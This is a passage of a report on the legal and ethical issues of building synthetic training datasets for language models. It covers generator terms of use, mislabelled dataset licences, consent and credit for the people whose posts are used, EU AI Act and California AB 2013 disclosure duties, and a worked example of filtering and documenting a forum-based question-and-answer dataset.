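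Agaram 2.5B, released in October 2026, is a Tamil chat model that three people trained from scratch. Under their rule for generated training conversations, commercial models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini could write the user's side, but only open-weight models could write the assistant's replies, which are the part the chat model learns to imitate.

Kumaresan and colleagues then audited the training data for an earlier version of the chat model. They found 1,056 conversations in which OpenAI's Codex had written the user's messages, as the rule allowed. They also found that Claude had rewritten 37 lines in a set of 122 question-and-answer pairs about the model's identity. Some of those lines were assistant replies, which broke the rule. The released model's data does not include the pairs.

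The rule lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, because OpenAI's clause covers any use of output to develop a competing model, and questions written by Codex are output too. The makers' better defence may be that a small Tamil model hardly competes with ChatGPT.

Much more commercial output came from datasets made by others. The model's makers accepted public datasets according to their licences, regardless of which model had generated the text. Tamil Alpaca contains 51,699 records whose English answers came from an OpenAI model, and Tamil Orca has 93,932 records from GPT-4 and Gemini. Together they supplied about 15% of the documents in an instruction collection used in the last stage of the model's initial training. This policy fits the legal difference between customers and downloaders fairly well, since the makers did not generate the text with those models themselves.

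Tamil Alpaca's label is a clearer problem. The dataset is a translation of Alpaca, which Stanford researchers released under the non-commercial licence CC BY-NC 4.0 and intended only for research. The translation's publisher labelled it GPL-3.0, a software licence that permits commercial use. A translator can license their own contribution but can't remove restrictions on the original.

The scope of that restriction is less clear. An OpenAI model wrote most of Alpaca from 175 human-written examples, so under the Copyright Office's approach the Stanford researchers may own little beyond those examples and their selection of the records. A commercial user could argue that most of the answers have no copyright and can be used without a licence. That argument might well succeed in an American court, but the label "GPL-3.0" would still be wrong.

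The makers also used two tools to turn scanned books into text. The licence for Bodhan AI's tool treats a model trained substantially on its output as a derivative, and Sarvam AI's terms restrict training on output without written permission. Text from the two tools made up 0.27% of one training stage and 0.89% of the other, roughly 175 million of 50 billion tokens in total. The makers asked both companies for permission in October. Sarvam replied but did not grant it, and Bodhan had not replied when the report appeared.

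Kumaresan and colleagues nevertheless released Agaram under Apache 2.0. They think a model trained on a dataset isn't a copy or adaptation of it, but they admit that this is unsettled and point out that their view doesn't address any conditions on using a tool. In a notice with the model, they explain that the licence covers only their own rights, and they name the material with other terms. Someone building a commercial product on Agaram can use the notice to identify the risk, but still has to judge it.

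### Audits of dataset licences

Tamil Alpaca's label isn't unusual. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative traced more than 1,800 text datasets to their origins. It found that on popular hosting sites, over 70% of licences were missing and over half of those given were wrong.

Later audits followed licences through several generations of reuse. *Do Not Trust Licenses You See* (2025), from the South Korean company LG AI Research, examined 2,852 datasets whose own licences appeared to allow commercial use. After the researchers checked the datasets these were built from, only 605 (21%) still did. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) found that in 35.5% of cases where developers built an application on a published model, they released it under a permissive licence without the model's restrictive terms.

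Synthetic data can make this worse, because each round of rewriting adds a generator with its own terms and makes the original harder to recognise. One remedy is to label each part of a dataset separately. *Morphology Aware Reversible Semantic Tokenization and Hierarchical Word Composition* (2026) describes another Tamil project, which keeps its Apache-licensed code apart from share-alike word lists and labels synthetic text with the model that wrote it. Where a source's licence doesn't allow redistribution, the project publishes identifiers and reconstruction scripts instead of the text.

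### Starting from openly licensed text

A creator can avoid many of these problems by choosing sources whose owners already permit reuse. For *The German Commons* (2025), Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues assembled 154.56 billion tokens of German text from 41 sources. They required an explicit open licence for every document and recorded it beside the text. They rejected non-commercial and research-only licences. They also rejected collections whose publisher had licensed the compilation but not the texts inside it, a rule that excludes most web scrapes.

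They began with the German part of Common Corpus, an open collection, and cut it from 112 billion tokens to 70 billion by applying stricter licensing and quality criteria. They trusted the licences that publishers declared and didn't audit them independently, but tried to limit the risk of false labels by relying mainly on institutions such as national libraries and universities.

Some questions of ownership remain. One source consists of readers' comments on an Austrian newspaper's website, released under CC BY in collaboration with the newspaper. The newspaper could license the comments only if its readers had given it that right.

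Projects also disagree about share-alike text. Gienapp and colleagues accept it, but KL3M, an English collection of 1.35 trillion tokens drawn mostly from government records, excludes it, including Wikipedia. A creator who wants to release synthetic data under a permissive licence has good reason to exclude share-alike text too, but one who is content with CC BY-SA would lose a very useful source by excluding it.

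Open text also differs from the current web. Newspaper archives and public-domain books supply nearly four-fifths of the tokens in German Commons, and the largest newspaper source runs from 1671 to 1994. Rewriting an 1890 newspaper could modernise its language but can't add later events.

The creator still has to choose a generator. If Claude rewrites the old newspapers, Anthropic's restrictions apply to the creator even though no copyright does. An Apache-licensed generator avoids those restrictions, but its developer may have trained it on unlicensed pages, and it could reproduce some of their wording. Comma, the model trained on openly licensed text, reduces that risk too, although attribution and share-alike conditions could still apply to anything it reproduces.

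## What is owed to the people whose work and words are used?

A synthetic dataset can comply with copyright, privacy and licensing law and still treat people unfairly. *ARTificial*, an essay in the Yale Law Journal, criticises the habit of assuming that unethical uses of generative AI must be illegal. Even if the Lyon company's questions and answers break no law, the Harwich blogger, the retired pilot and Joan Pettifer might object, each for a different reason.

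### Does posting publicly mean agreeing to this use?

The pilot may have grounds for objecting to the use of his post in a dataset, even though he described his illness on an open forum and can hardly complain that strangers read about it. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (2019) argues that privacy requires information about people to flow according to the norms of the setting it comes from, not that it be kept secret. Under this theory, called contextual integrity, the norms depend on whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and the terms on which it passes. Consent is only one possible term, and others include confidentiality, payment and reciprocity.

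Her theory explains why "it was public anyway" is a poor answer. Ten shoppers who each glimpse the contents of someone's basket on ten different days learn much less than one company that records every visit. The pilot's post changes in several ways when the company uses it:

| | On the forum | In the synthetic dataset |
|---|---|---|
| About whom | The pilot, under a username | The pilot, unnamed |
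| Sender | The pilot | The Lyon company |
| Recipients | Other beekeepers and passing readers | AI developers and their users |
| Type of information | His health, as part of a story about lifting hives | His health, as a training example |
| Terms | He shares his experience and gets advice | Anyone may download it for any purpose |

Nissenbaum counts such a change against the new use but doesn't think it settles the matter, because some new uses are better than the old norms. She would weigh the interests of everyone affected, wider values such as fairness, and the purpose of the original setting. Patients who fear that their doctors will pass on what they say may lie or stay away, which defeats the purpose of medicine. Similarly, beekeepers who expect companies to collect their posts may stop mentioning their illnesses, and other members would lose useful advice. The company could reply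 that its chatbot will help disabled beekeepers. That is a good reason to include advice on lifting hives, but the company can include it without using the pilot's story.

Nissenbaum also rejects the idea that permission to hold data covers whatever a company derives from it. The American retailer Target worked out from purchase records which customers were pregnant, and the norms for shopping lists did not make that acceptable. By the same reasoning, an answer that reveals the pilot's diagnosis is still health information, however often a generator has reworded it. The theory gives no reason to object to an answer about the weight of a full hive, because it isn't about anyone. The theory also offers little support for the blogger's complaint about her sourdough prose, because that complaint is about her work.

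The opposing view is that nobody needs permission to learn from public material. Foundation for American Innovation's *Promote the Progress Legalize Learning* (2025) argues that copyright should not control learning "by brains or machines", and that the law should regulate a model's outputs instead. Atkinson, in *If AI Can Pirate the Internet, Why Can’t You?*, replies that if learning justified downloading almost anything, ordinary people could use the same excuse. That is a strong objection to using pirated books, but it is weak when applied to the blog, which anybody may read for free.

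James McIntyre has looked for a principle that would restrict AI training without restricting human learning. He argues that a website's owner may admit readers but forbid crawlers, just as an art gallery may admit visitors but forbid cameras. Bozenhard (2026), in *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training*, objects that this protects the site's owner but not the artists whose work appears there. Artists who depend on Instagram for their audience have little power to negotiate with Meta, which trains its own models on their public posts. McIntyre's argument would let the Harwich blogger forbid crawlers because she runs her own site, but the pilot would have to rely on whoever runs the forum.

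Bozenhard bases his alternative on the fact that people can answer for what they take from others. We blame plagiarists and praise James Joyce for what he made of Homer, but a model can't give reasons for its borrowing. Bozenhard admits that he has not yet turned this idea into a workable right. It also seems to fit synthetic data poorly, because a person chose the pages and wrote the prompt, and that person can answer for both. The idea is a better reason to expect dataset creators to give credit than to forbid them to use the pages.

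The comparison with learning is weaker for rewriting than for training. An artist interviewed for *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) compared scraping to tracing, which fan artists condemn unless the original artist offered the drawing as a template. Someone who reads 40 baking blogs and then writes a guide to bread has learned from them, but paraphrasing a single blog, post by post, and publishing the result is closer to tracing, even if each paraphrase is different enough to be lawful.

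### What people say when asked

Public opinion seems to favour requiring consent, though the evidence is limited. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) reports a survey in which 90% of the public and 64% of AI practitioners opposed training without explicit consent. Support was 4% among the public and 31% among practitioners.

The paper presents this as a result about copyrighted material, but the survey question was whether companies "should be able to train models on publicly available data", such as social media posts, PDFs and YouTube videos, "without explicit informed consent". The question didn't refer to copyright or synthetic data. Someone might oppose training on their posts but accept training on anonymous answers made from them, or might object more strongly because the rewriting hides their contribution. The question also didn't include any drawback of requiring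 consent, such as a less capable model.

Loakman and Lin collected the answers in 2025 from 212 members of the public and 76 practitioners, after excluding practitioners whose self-rated knowledge of AI was too low. They recruited through university email lists, social media, industry contacts and a survey-exchange site. Most respondents were European, over half were born between 1981 and 1996, and all were adults who could answer in English. The sample may also be biased against AI, since only 10% of the public respondents expected it to be good for society in the long term, compared with 17% in a much larger American survey by the Pew Research Center. A bias of that size would hardly reverse a 90% majority, but the exact percentages aren't reliable estimates for any country's population.

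### The charge of laundering

Some creators call synthetic data "data laundering", according to Fast Company Middle East's *Synthetic data is the new AI gold rush*. A 2022 essay by Andy Baio, cited in *The Synthetic Mirror* (2025), used the phrase differently, for academic and non-profit researchers who shield technology companies from accountability. In both cases, an extra step separates the company that benefits from the people whose material it uses.

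The blogger can't claim credit or payment, or complain about an ignored opt-out, unless she can find out that someone used her post. Rewriting the post makes that harder, because it weakens the tests for whether a model was trained on a given text. *Combating Data Laundering in LLM Training* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to detect training on a text when the model has seen only restyled versions of it, but few bloggers could use it.

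*Real Risks of Fake Data* (2024) argues that synthetic data obscures where data came from, which makes it harder for the FTC to show that a company collected it deceptively. The paper suggests that if the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had trained its facial recognition on synthetic faces, the FTC would have had to base its case on the company's unfair use of the system. Orders that cover derived data reduce this problem, but only if the company's records show which data it derived from which source.

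Synthetic data can protect people by replacing data that would otherwise be collected from them, but it doesn't help those whose data was used to make it. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025) finds that synthetic face datasets can train recognition systems about as well as CASIA-WebFace, a widely used collection of real photographs, and sometimes better. A developer who uses a synthetic dataset doesn't have to collect photographs of real people. But the makers of these datasets commonly trained their generators on collections such as CASIA-WebFace, which contains 494,414 photographs of 10,575 people, taken from the film website IMDb without their consent.

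Leaving out names protects the pilot but deprives the blogger of credit. The company can protect him and still credit her by removing identifying details from the answers and listing the websites it used separately. For a small support group, even the site's name might reveal too much. Except in such cases, the charge of laundering seems fair when a dataset's creator could publish such a list but chooses not to.

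### Competing with the people who supplied the text

The blogger may care less about how the company got her post than about what it builds. If a chatbot answers questions about bread, fewer people may visit her blog. Fagan (2026) notes in *Training Data Governance* that AI summaries have sharply reduced traffic to the sites they draw on, which threatens the supply of new writing that AI developers need. Catanzaro seems to exaggerate in expecting cheap automated content to become a "perfect substitute" for human art in the market, since research cited by Loakman and Lin shows that people rate a work lower when they think AI made it.

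Losing customers to a competitor isn't normally a wrong, but the blogger's complaint is that her own work helped to build the competitor. *AI Art is Theft* (2024) concludes that image generators involve an unethical kind of labour theft. How well that conclusion applies to synthetic data depends on how much the dataset takes from one person. A maths problem that borrows a bakery and a date from the blog does the blogger no noticeable harm. Rewriting a columnist's whole archive to train a model that writes similar columns is much worse. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) warns that models trained on a creator's lifetime of work can mimic their style and put their livelihood at risk.

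Wide access to web data also has public benefits. ITIF's *How Rules for Publicly Available Data Are Shaping the Future of AI* (2026), from a think tank that argues for such access, says that models trained only on licensed collections would struggle with informal language, regional dialects and niche subjects. It also suggests that access to data may help explain why American organisations produced 40 notable models in 2025 and EU ones only three. That is weak evidence, because American developers also have far more money and computing power. The point about dialects is more convincing, because licensed news archives contain little everyday regional speech.

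Open datasets spread the benefit more widely than private ones, and the case for them is especially strong for languages with little text. The three makers of the Tamil model Agaram could hardly have negotiated with every Tamil writer online. One could argue that everyone who benefits from AI has a duty to contribute data, much as people who benefit from herd immunity have a duty to get vaccinated. That argument is more persuasive when a Tamil model is free than when a company charges Tamil speakers for access.

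But a small language also depends heavily on its few writers. If one newspaper supplies a fifth of all the text in a language and loses its readers to a chatbot, the language loses much of its new writing. *Real Risks of Fake Data* suggests that communities could make synthetic data about themselves, and points to the movement for Indigenous data sovereignty as a model. The people who supply the text would then decide what to make from it and be more likely to share in the benefit.

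### People who never posted anything

Joan Pettifer never posted about her life online, so the blogger's permission doesn't show whether Pettifer minds. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), which examines a web-scraped dataset, highlights personal data uploaded by someone other than the person it describes. It recommends that dataset curators ideally ask people for explicit assent, though a scraper can seldom reach everyone described on the pages it collects.

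Children have even less say. Suppose a member of the beekeeping forum writes that his nine-year-old granddaughter nearly died after a sting. Nissenbaum points out that a parent or guardian may have to consent, and the grandfather may be neither. Even if her parents agree, they can't know what she will want at 19, when hundreds of versions of the story may be circulating. The company should leave her story out, because a question about sting allergies is just as useful without it.

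Synthetic data can also affect people who appear in none of its sources. Suppose a hundred people with the pilot's disease agree to let a company make synthetic data from their posts. A model trained on that data might learn to recognise signs of the disease in the writing of someone who has told no one about it. Getting consent from the hundred people and deleting their names wouldn't protect that person. Only a limit on how people may use the model would.

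### Would the proposed remedies survive rewriting?

In *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work*, Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 artists, writers and programmers about consent, credit and compensation. Each of the usual remedies provides only some of these, and several stop working once a model has rewritten the sources and a developer has mixed the outputs.

**Prior consent** respects people's wishes best. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) argues for letting people give more nuanced permission than a single yes or no. An illustrator might allow training on her work but not the generation of pictures in her style. A dataset creator can honour such conditions by attaching them to every record made from her work, but a model trained on records with different conditions can't easily keep them apart. The non-profit OpenMined calls this "use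 bundling" in *AI’s data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques*, because owners must support either everything a model might produce or nothing. Prior consent is practical for a few thousand commissioned texts but not for a general web scrape.

**Opting out** requires less of the dataset's creator and more of everyone else. *Don't train your model on my novel* finds that a sizeable minority of recent novels have a statement on the copyright page forbidding AI training, probably without legal force. The dataset's creator can respect these statements before rewriting a book, provided the cleaning software hasn't already deleted the copyright page. After the rewriting, the creator can honour an opt-out only if they can link each record to its source. Opting out also works badly for people who don't know they are included. O'Reilly's *Changing contexts and intents* reports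 that when IBM used Flickr photographs in a face dataset, anyone who wanted a picture removed had to supply its original web address. Someone whose story appears only as a paraphrase is even less likely to find it.

**Collective licensing** copes better with mixing, because the developer pays for access to the whole collection and doesn't have to trace each output. A society such as GEMA then divides the money among its members. But forum members and most bloggers have no society to collect for them, and a collective licence can override society members who would rather refuse. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* (Pasquale, Malone and Ting, 2025) proposes a new "learnright" that would give creators a claim over the use of their work in training. ITIF describes experiments in which websites charge crawlers for entry, but the money would go to the site's owner, so the pilot would probably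 receive nothing for his post. Bozenhard raises the same objection to McIntyre.

**A payment fund**, perhaps financed by a levy on AI developers, could pay people even after their work has been rewritten and mixed with other work. The *Bartz* settlement shows that a fund can pay per listed work, without measuring how much each book influenced the model. But the more works there are, the less each would receive. If $1 million were divided equally among the 58,698 Wikipedia articles behind SYNTH, each article would receive about $17, to be shared among its editors. Divided among 300 million web pages, the same sum would come to a third of a cent per page. For a general web scrape, it would make more sense to spend the money on things that writers share, such as local journalism or archives in small languages.

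**Attribution** can mean naming the sources or measuring how much each one contributed. The dataset's creator can name the sources of rewritten text if they kept the links, but can credit only the whole collection if a generator was fitted to all of it. Measuring contributions is much harder. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) explains that when one model's output trains another, different inputs can lead to the same output, so nobody can reliably trace it to a single source. A synthetic answer giving 1998 as the year Pettifer opened her bakery might come from the blog, a local newspaper or a trade directory. A payment scheme that relied on such measurements would produce shares that look precise but have little evidence to support them.

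Hopkins and colleagues distinguish compensating people for a harm from preventing it. Once a developer has trained on the mixture, often only compensation is still possible. Payment might satisfy the blogger, who wanted a share of the value, but it cannot keep the pilot's diagnosis among beekeepers, as he wanted.

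## What must a dataset creator do and record?

Credit, payment and withdrawal all depend on knowing which page each synthetic record came from, and usually only the dataset's creator can record this. The disclosure laws in force in December 2026 seldom require such a record. They mostly apply to developers who release models, so they generally don't cover someone who only publishes a dataset. But those developers have to describe their training data, and they can't describe someone else's dataset without its creator's help.

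### The EU's duties for model providers

According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build those models into their own products, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law (including opt-outs), and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models only have to adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary, unless the model poses systemic risks. *Annex XI* of the Act requires the technical documentation to cover where the training data came from, how the provider obtained, selected and cleaned it, and how many data points it contains.

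The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video (*Learn more about guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*). A common estimate of the number of operations is six times the model's parameters times its training tokens. For Agaram, the Tamil model with 2.5 billion parameters and about 50 billion training tokens, this gives 7.5 × 10^20, less than a hundredth of the threshold.

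If the Lyon company publishes questions and answers but no model, Article 53 does not apply to it. According to the European Commission's *Recital 89* page, lawmakers think people who release other AI components under a free and open-source licence should not owe duties to the companies that use them, but should be encouraged to publish data sheets. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 103* defines components to include data but treats those supplied for a price differently. A company that sells a dataset to the maker of a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, may therefore owe the buyer some information. The high-risk rules will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

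### What the public summary asks about synthetic data

Providers must write the summary on the official form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (July 2025). The form treats scraped pages, public datasets and synthetic data differently.

A provider that scraped web pages must name its crawlers, give the dates of collection and list the top 10% of domains by amount of content scraped. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. The provider must also name and link to each public dataset that makes up more than 3% of all the public data of that type it used, and describe the others generally. If it made or commissioned synthetic data, it must name any generator that is on the market and describe any other generator, sometimes including what that generator was trained on.

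A public synthetic dataset goes in the section on public datasets. If a developer trains on 10 trillion tokens of public text, the 3% threshold is 300 billion tokens. The developer must then name FinePhrase, which has 486 billion tokens, but can cover SYNTH, which has about 80 billion, with a general description. It doesn't have to list the websites behind either dataset. A blogger who wants to know whether her posts are in FinePhrase would have to follow the link and rely on what its makers published there.

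The form is less clear about whether a provider that scrapes pages, rewrites them and trains only on the result must list the pages' domains. The better reading is that it must, because the Commission wants the summary to help rights holders enforce their rights, and a provider could otherwise remove any website from its list by paraphrasing its pages. The provider could argue that it didn't train on the pages themselves, or it might call light rephrasing "cleaning", which the section on synthetic data excludes.

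Even a complete summary doesn't identify individual works. The Commission recommends that providers answer rights holders' questions about domains not on the list, but this is voluntary.

### The Code of Practice and other people's datasets

Providers can use the copyright chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they have an adequate copyright policy. Signatories promise to put the policy in a single document, respect paywalls and robots.txt, avoid websites that courts or authorities have identified as persistent large-scale infringers, take technical measures against infringing output, and give rights holders a way to complain. Keeping these promises does not prove that a provider has complied with copyright law.

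The final Code's crawling commitments don't cover archives scraped by others, though it notes that copyright law still applies to that content. Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Office Publishes Third Draft of EU AI Act-Related General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports that an earlier draft would have required signatories to make reasonable efforts to find out whether third parties' crawlers had followed robots.txt.

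Providers use the official summary form to report which opt-outs they honoured and, where applicable, which ones their dataset suppliers honoured. A provider that used the Lyon company's dataset would have to ask the company for this information or leave its answer incomplete.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, inspect models, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish a summary.

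The Commission's first regulatory move under the Act was to send information requests to more than 30 companies (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). A spokesman said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright (AFP, 2026, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*). Such requests may or may not lead to a formal investigation.

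The summaries published so far would be of little use to most website owners. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, reports that no provider had listed the websites it crawled. Most providers named Common Crawl but not which dated snapshots they had used, and many were vague about synthetic data even though the form has specific fields for it. The Lab's grades reflect its own reading of the Act, but a missing list of domains is a clear omission for any provider that runs a crawler.

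The European Commission is also studying a registry where rights holders could record opt-outs as digital fingerprints of their works, according to its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026). A dataset creator could check pages against such a registry, but probably only before rewriting them, since a paraphrase is unlikely to have the same fingerprint as the original.

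### California's AB 2013

Since 1 January 2026, AB 2013 has required developers to post a summary of their training data before offering a generative AI system to Californians, even for free. The law also covers systems released since January 2022. According to Perkins Coie's *AB 2013 New California AI Law Mandates Disclosure GenAI Training Data*, a developer is anyone who designs, codes, produces or substantially modifies an AI system for public use, and fine-tuning can count as a substantial modification. The law has no exemption for small companies and no general exemption for open-weight models (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

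The Lyon company doesn't need to post a summary for a dataset. It would have to post one if it fine-tuned a small open model into a hobby chatbot and let Californians use it, although Article 53 would probably not apply to that model.

AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* lists twelve topics that the summary has to address. They include the datasets' sources or owners, their size, whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information, and how the developer cleaned them. The twelfth is whether the developer used synthetic data generation. A developer can answer yes without naming the generator or explaining what the synthetic data came from.

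The other topics also apply to a synthetic dataset, but the answers reveal less than one might expect. A developer would probably only have to name the Lyon company as the source of its dataset, not the forums. The question about personal information uses the definition in California's privacy act, which excludes publicly available information. A developer could therefore answer no even if the dataset repeated what the retired pilot wrote about his illness on an open forum.

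AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own, and California would probably enforce it through its unfair competition law. xAI has challenged AB 2013, arguing that it compels the company to speak and to reveal trade secrets. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law while the case proceeds, criticizing xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November, so developers still have to comply.

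Legal experts warn in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* that a broad ruling for xAI could also endanger other American disclosure laws. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, supports California and argues in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that courts should be more lenient towards laws that require accurate information about commercial products. The trade-secret argument seems weak against the question about synthetic data, since competitors learn almost nothing from a yes. It is stronger against a demand for detailed sources, but developers' summaries have so far mostly named broad categories.

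### Other disclosure laws

Other laws could affect a dataset creator or its customers. In California, businesses that sell personal information about people they have no direct relationship with must register as data brokers every year and disclose whether they have sold data to developers of generative AI. This law can apply to someone who sells only a dataset, but it also excludes publicly available information. Since July 2026, companies covered by Connecticut's privacy law have had to state in their privacy notices whether they collect, use or sell personal data to train large language models. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, requires operators of high-impact systems to be able to outline what data they trained on.

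Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output as artificial in machine-readable form. It is unclear whether this covers a creator who runs an open-weight model to generate a dataset. Adding a field that labels each record as machine-written takes almost no effort, so there is little reason not to do it.

### A worked example with 250,000 pages

Suppose the Lyon company wants to publish a dataset that anyone can use to build a chatbot about hobbies. It has the addresses of 200,000 public forum pages and 50,000 news articles, and plans to have an open-weight model rewrite them as questions and answers. It will not train a model itself. All the counts and thresholds below are invented.

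The table separates what French and EU law require of the company from what is only prudent.

| Step | Legal duty | Prudence |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Leave out pages with a valid opt-out, or get a licence; do not bypass paywalls | Respect objections written in ordinary prose; check again just before downloading |
| Assessments | Assess legitimate interest; assess the impact on people if the risk is likely to be high; publish a notice | Let people object before collection starts |
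| Personal data | Collect no more than necessary; keep out sensitive data unless an exemption applies | Check a sample by hand |
| Generator | Follow its licence; sign a data-processing contract with any outside host | Keep a copy of the exact model and prompt |
| Tests | No set test, but the company must not publish infringing text or disclose personal data unlawfully | Fixed thresholds and attempts to identify people |
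| Licence and data card | Follow the source licences; do not call identifiable data anonymous | Publish a data card |
| Complaints | Answer privacy requests, normally within a month; tell recipients about deletions where feasible | Withdraw records when a website objects later |

### Choosing the sources

Before downloading any pages, the company goes through their addresses and saves a dated copy of each website's robots.txt file, any other machine-readable opt-out and the terms of use. Machine-readable opt-outs cover 22,000 of the forum pages and 29,000 of the news articles. The company has to drop or license these pages.

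Opt-outs remove more than half of the news articles, so a licence for them would be worth considering. It would have to allow the company to publish rewritten versions, which a licence to train a model might not allow. The company decides it can't afford a news licence.

Another 16,000 forum pages and 2,000 articles are on websites that object only in their terms of use. The company drops these too, because the law is unsettled on whether an opt-out written in prose is valid, and other pages about the same hobbies are easy to find. It also removes 1,000 articles behind paywalls and 2,000 pages from a forum used mainly by children.

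For this step, the company keeps a list of websites with the saved files for each site, the decision, the reason and the name of the person who decided. It repeats the check on the day it downloads the pages, since a website may have opted out in the meantime.

### Assessing the effect on people

The company must assess its legitimate interest before it collects any personal data. If the project is likely to put people at high risk, the company must also carry out a data protection impact assessment, which is a fuller study of the risks to them. European regulators use nine warning signs and generally expect this assessment if a project shows two of them. This project shows at least two, because it is large and the forums are likely to contain health information.

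The assessments affect what the company collects. It considers downloading the members' profiles, which would help it judge who gives reliable advice, but decides that the threads are enough. It also considers keeping the dataset private. Publishing it makes the project more useful to others but is also the project's greatest risk, because the company can't recall copies. It decides to publish but leave out personal stories, even harmless ones.

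The company then posts a notice that names the websites, explains the project and includes a form for objections. The notice is required, but the company chooses to wait four weeks after posting it before downloading anything. It keeps dated copies of both assessments and records the alternatives it rejected and why. If the impact assessment had found that a high risk remained despite the safeguards, the company would have had to consult the CNIL before starting.

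### Filtering the pages

After downloading the remaining pages, the company runs software to find those that contain sensitive information or are mainly about a private person. It deletes these pages. Masking the details instead would save more useful text, but it would leave clues to the person's identity, such as "a retired harbour pilot". It masks usernames and contact details in the rest. Finally, it removes near-duplicates, such as news agency reports that appeared in several newspapers.

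| | Forum pages | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Original list | 200,000 | 50,000 |
| Machine-readable opt-out | −22,000 | −29,000 |
| Objection only in the terms | −16,000 | −2,000 |
| Children's forum or paywall | −2,000 | −1,000 |
| Sensitive information | −6,000 | −1,000 |
| Mainly about a private person | −10,000 | −2,000 |
| Near-duplicates | −7,000 | −2,000 |
| Left to rewrite | 137,000 | 13,000 |

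Two employees then read a random sample of 2,000 of the remaining 150,000 pages and find sensitive information on four. That suggests about 300 such pages in the whole collection, but the sample is small, so the true number could plausibly be from about 80 to 770. The company deletes the four pages, adjusts the filter to catch similar ones and runs it again. For simplicity, the counts below ignore these few extra deletions. The company records the filter version, the sample and the errors so that it can show a regulator that what remained was hard to find.

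### Choosing the generator

The company chooses an open-weight model under the Apache 2.0 licence and runs it on its own computers. A commercial service might write better questions, but its terms would probably forbid using its output to build competing models, which many users of this dataset would want to do. The company would also have to send 150,000 pages to another business and sign a data-processing contract with it.

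The company picks a small model, since these tend to memorise less of their training data than large ones. A model trained only on openly licensed text would reduce the risk further, but the company finds the available ones write poor French. It checks what the developer of its chosen model has published about the training data and whether any regulator has ruled against it. It saves the model's exact version, its licence, the prompt and the settings.

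The dataset creator prompts the generator to write four question-and-answer pairs per page, using only facts useful to someone with the hobby and leaving out private people, jokes, comparisons and quotations. This produces 600,000 pairs.

### Testing the questions and answers

The company compares each pair with its source page, then tests whether anyone can identify people from the pairs.

| Test | Rule for removal | Pairs removed |
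|---|---|---|
| Shared wording | Eight or more consecutive words from the page | 21,000 |
| Distinctive expression | A joke, comparison or striking phrase that a reader recognises from the page | 9,000 |
| Direct identifiers | A private person's name, username or contact details | 6,000 |
| Personal stories | One person's experience, even without a name | 64,000 |
| Left to publish | | 500,000 |

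No number of shared words is legally safe, but a limit of eight is below the 11-word extract in *Infopaq*. A limit of five would catch more copying but would also flag many plain statements of fact. A retold joke can pass any word limit, so a second model flags possible jokes and comparisons for a person to check. A person also reads every pair made from an opinion column, because more of a column's value is in the writing.

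The rule about personal stories comes from a trial. An employee who hasn't seen the sources takes 1,000 random pairs and spends up to ten minutes on each, searching the web for anyone it might describe. This is about four weeks' work. The employee identifies 12 people, all from pairs that tell a personal story, so the company removes every such pair. This also removes some good advice, but checking the stories one at a time would take far longer.

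In a second trial with 1,000 new pairs, the searcher identifies nobody. When a random sample of n contains no cases, the true rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Here that is 0.3%, so up to 1,500 of the 500,000 pairs could still identify someone to a searcher like this one. The company therefore doesn't advertise the dataset as anonymous and continues to treat it as possibly containing personal data. It keeps the thresholds, the results of both trials and a note of each rule it changed.

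### The provenance record

Under the mining exception, the company has to delete the scraped pages after the tests, but it can keep a record of where each pair came from without storing the page's text.

| Field | Example | Published? |
|---|---|---|
| Pair number and dataset version | 318204, version 1.0 | Yes |
| Website | The beekeeping forum's domain | Yes |
| Page address | The address of the thread | No |
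| Date of download | 14 September 2026 | Month only |
| Opt-out check | No opt-out found on 14 September; saved files 0412 | Result only |
| Source licence | None stated; mining exception | Yes |
| Page fingerprint | A code computed from the page's text | No |
| Filters passed | Filter version 3; two usernames masked | Version only |
| Generator and prompt | Model name and version; prompt 7 | Yes |
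| Test results | Longest shared run: four words; no story found | Yes |
| Status | Published, corrected or withdrawn | Yes |

The company keeps the addresses of forum pages private because they would lead readers straight to the members. It publishes the addresses of news articles, which credits the publishers and makes the answers easier to check.

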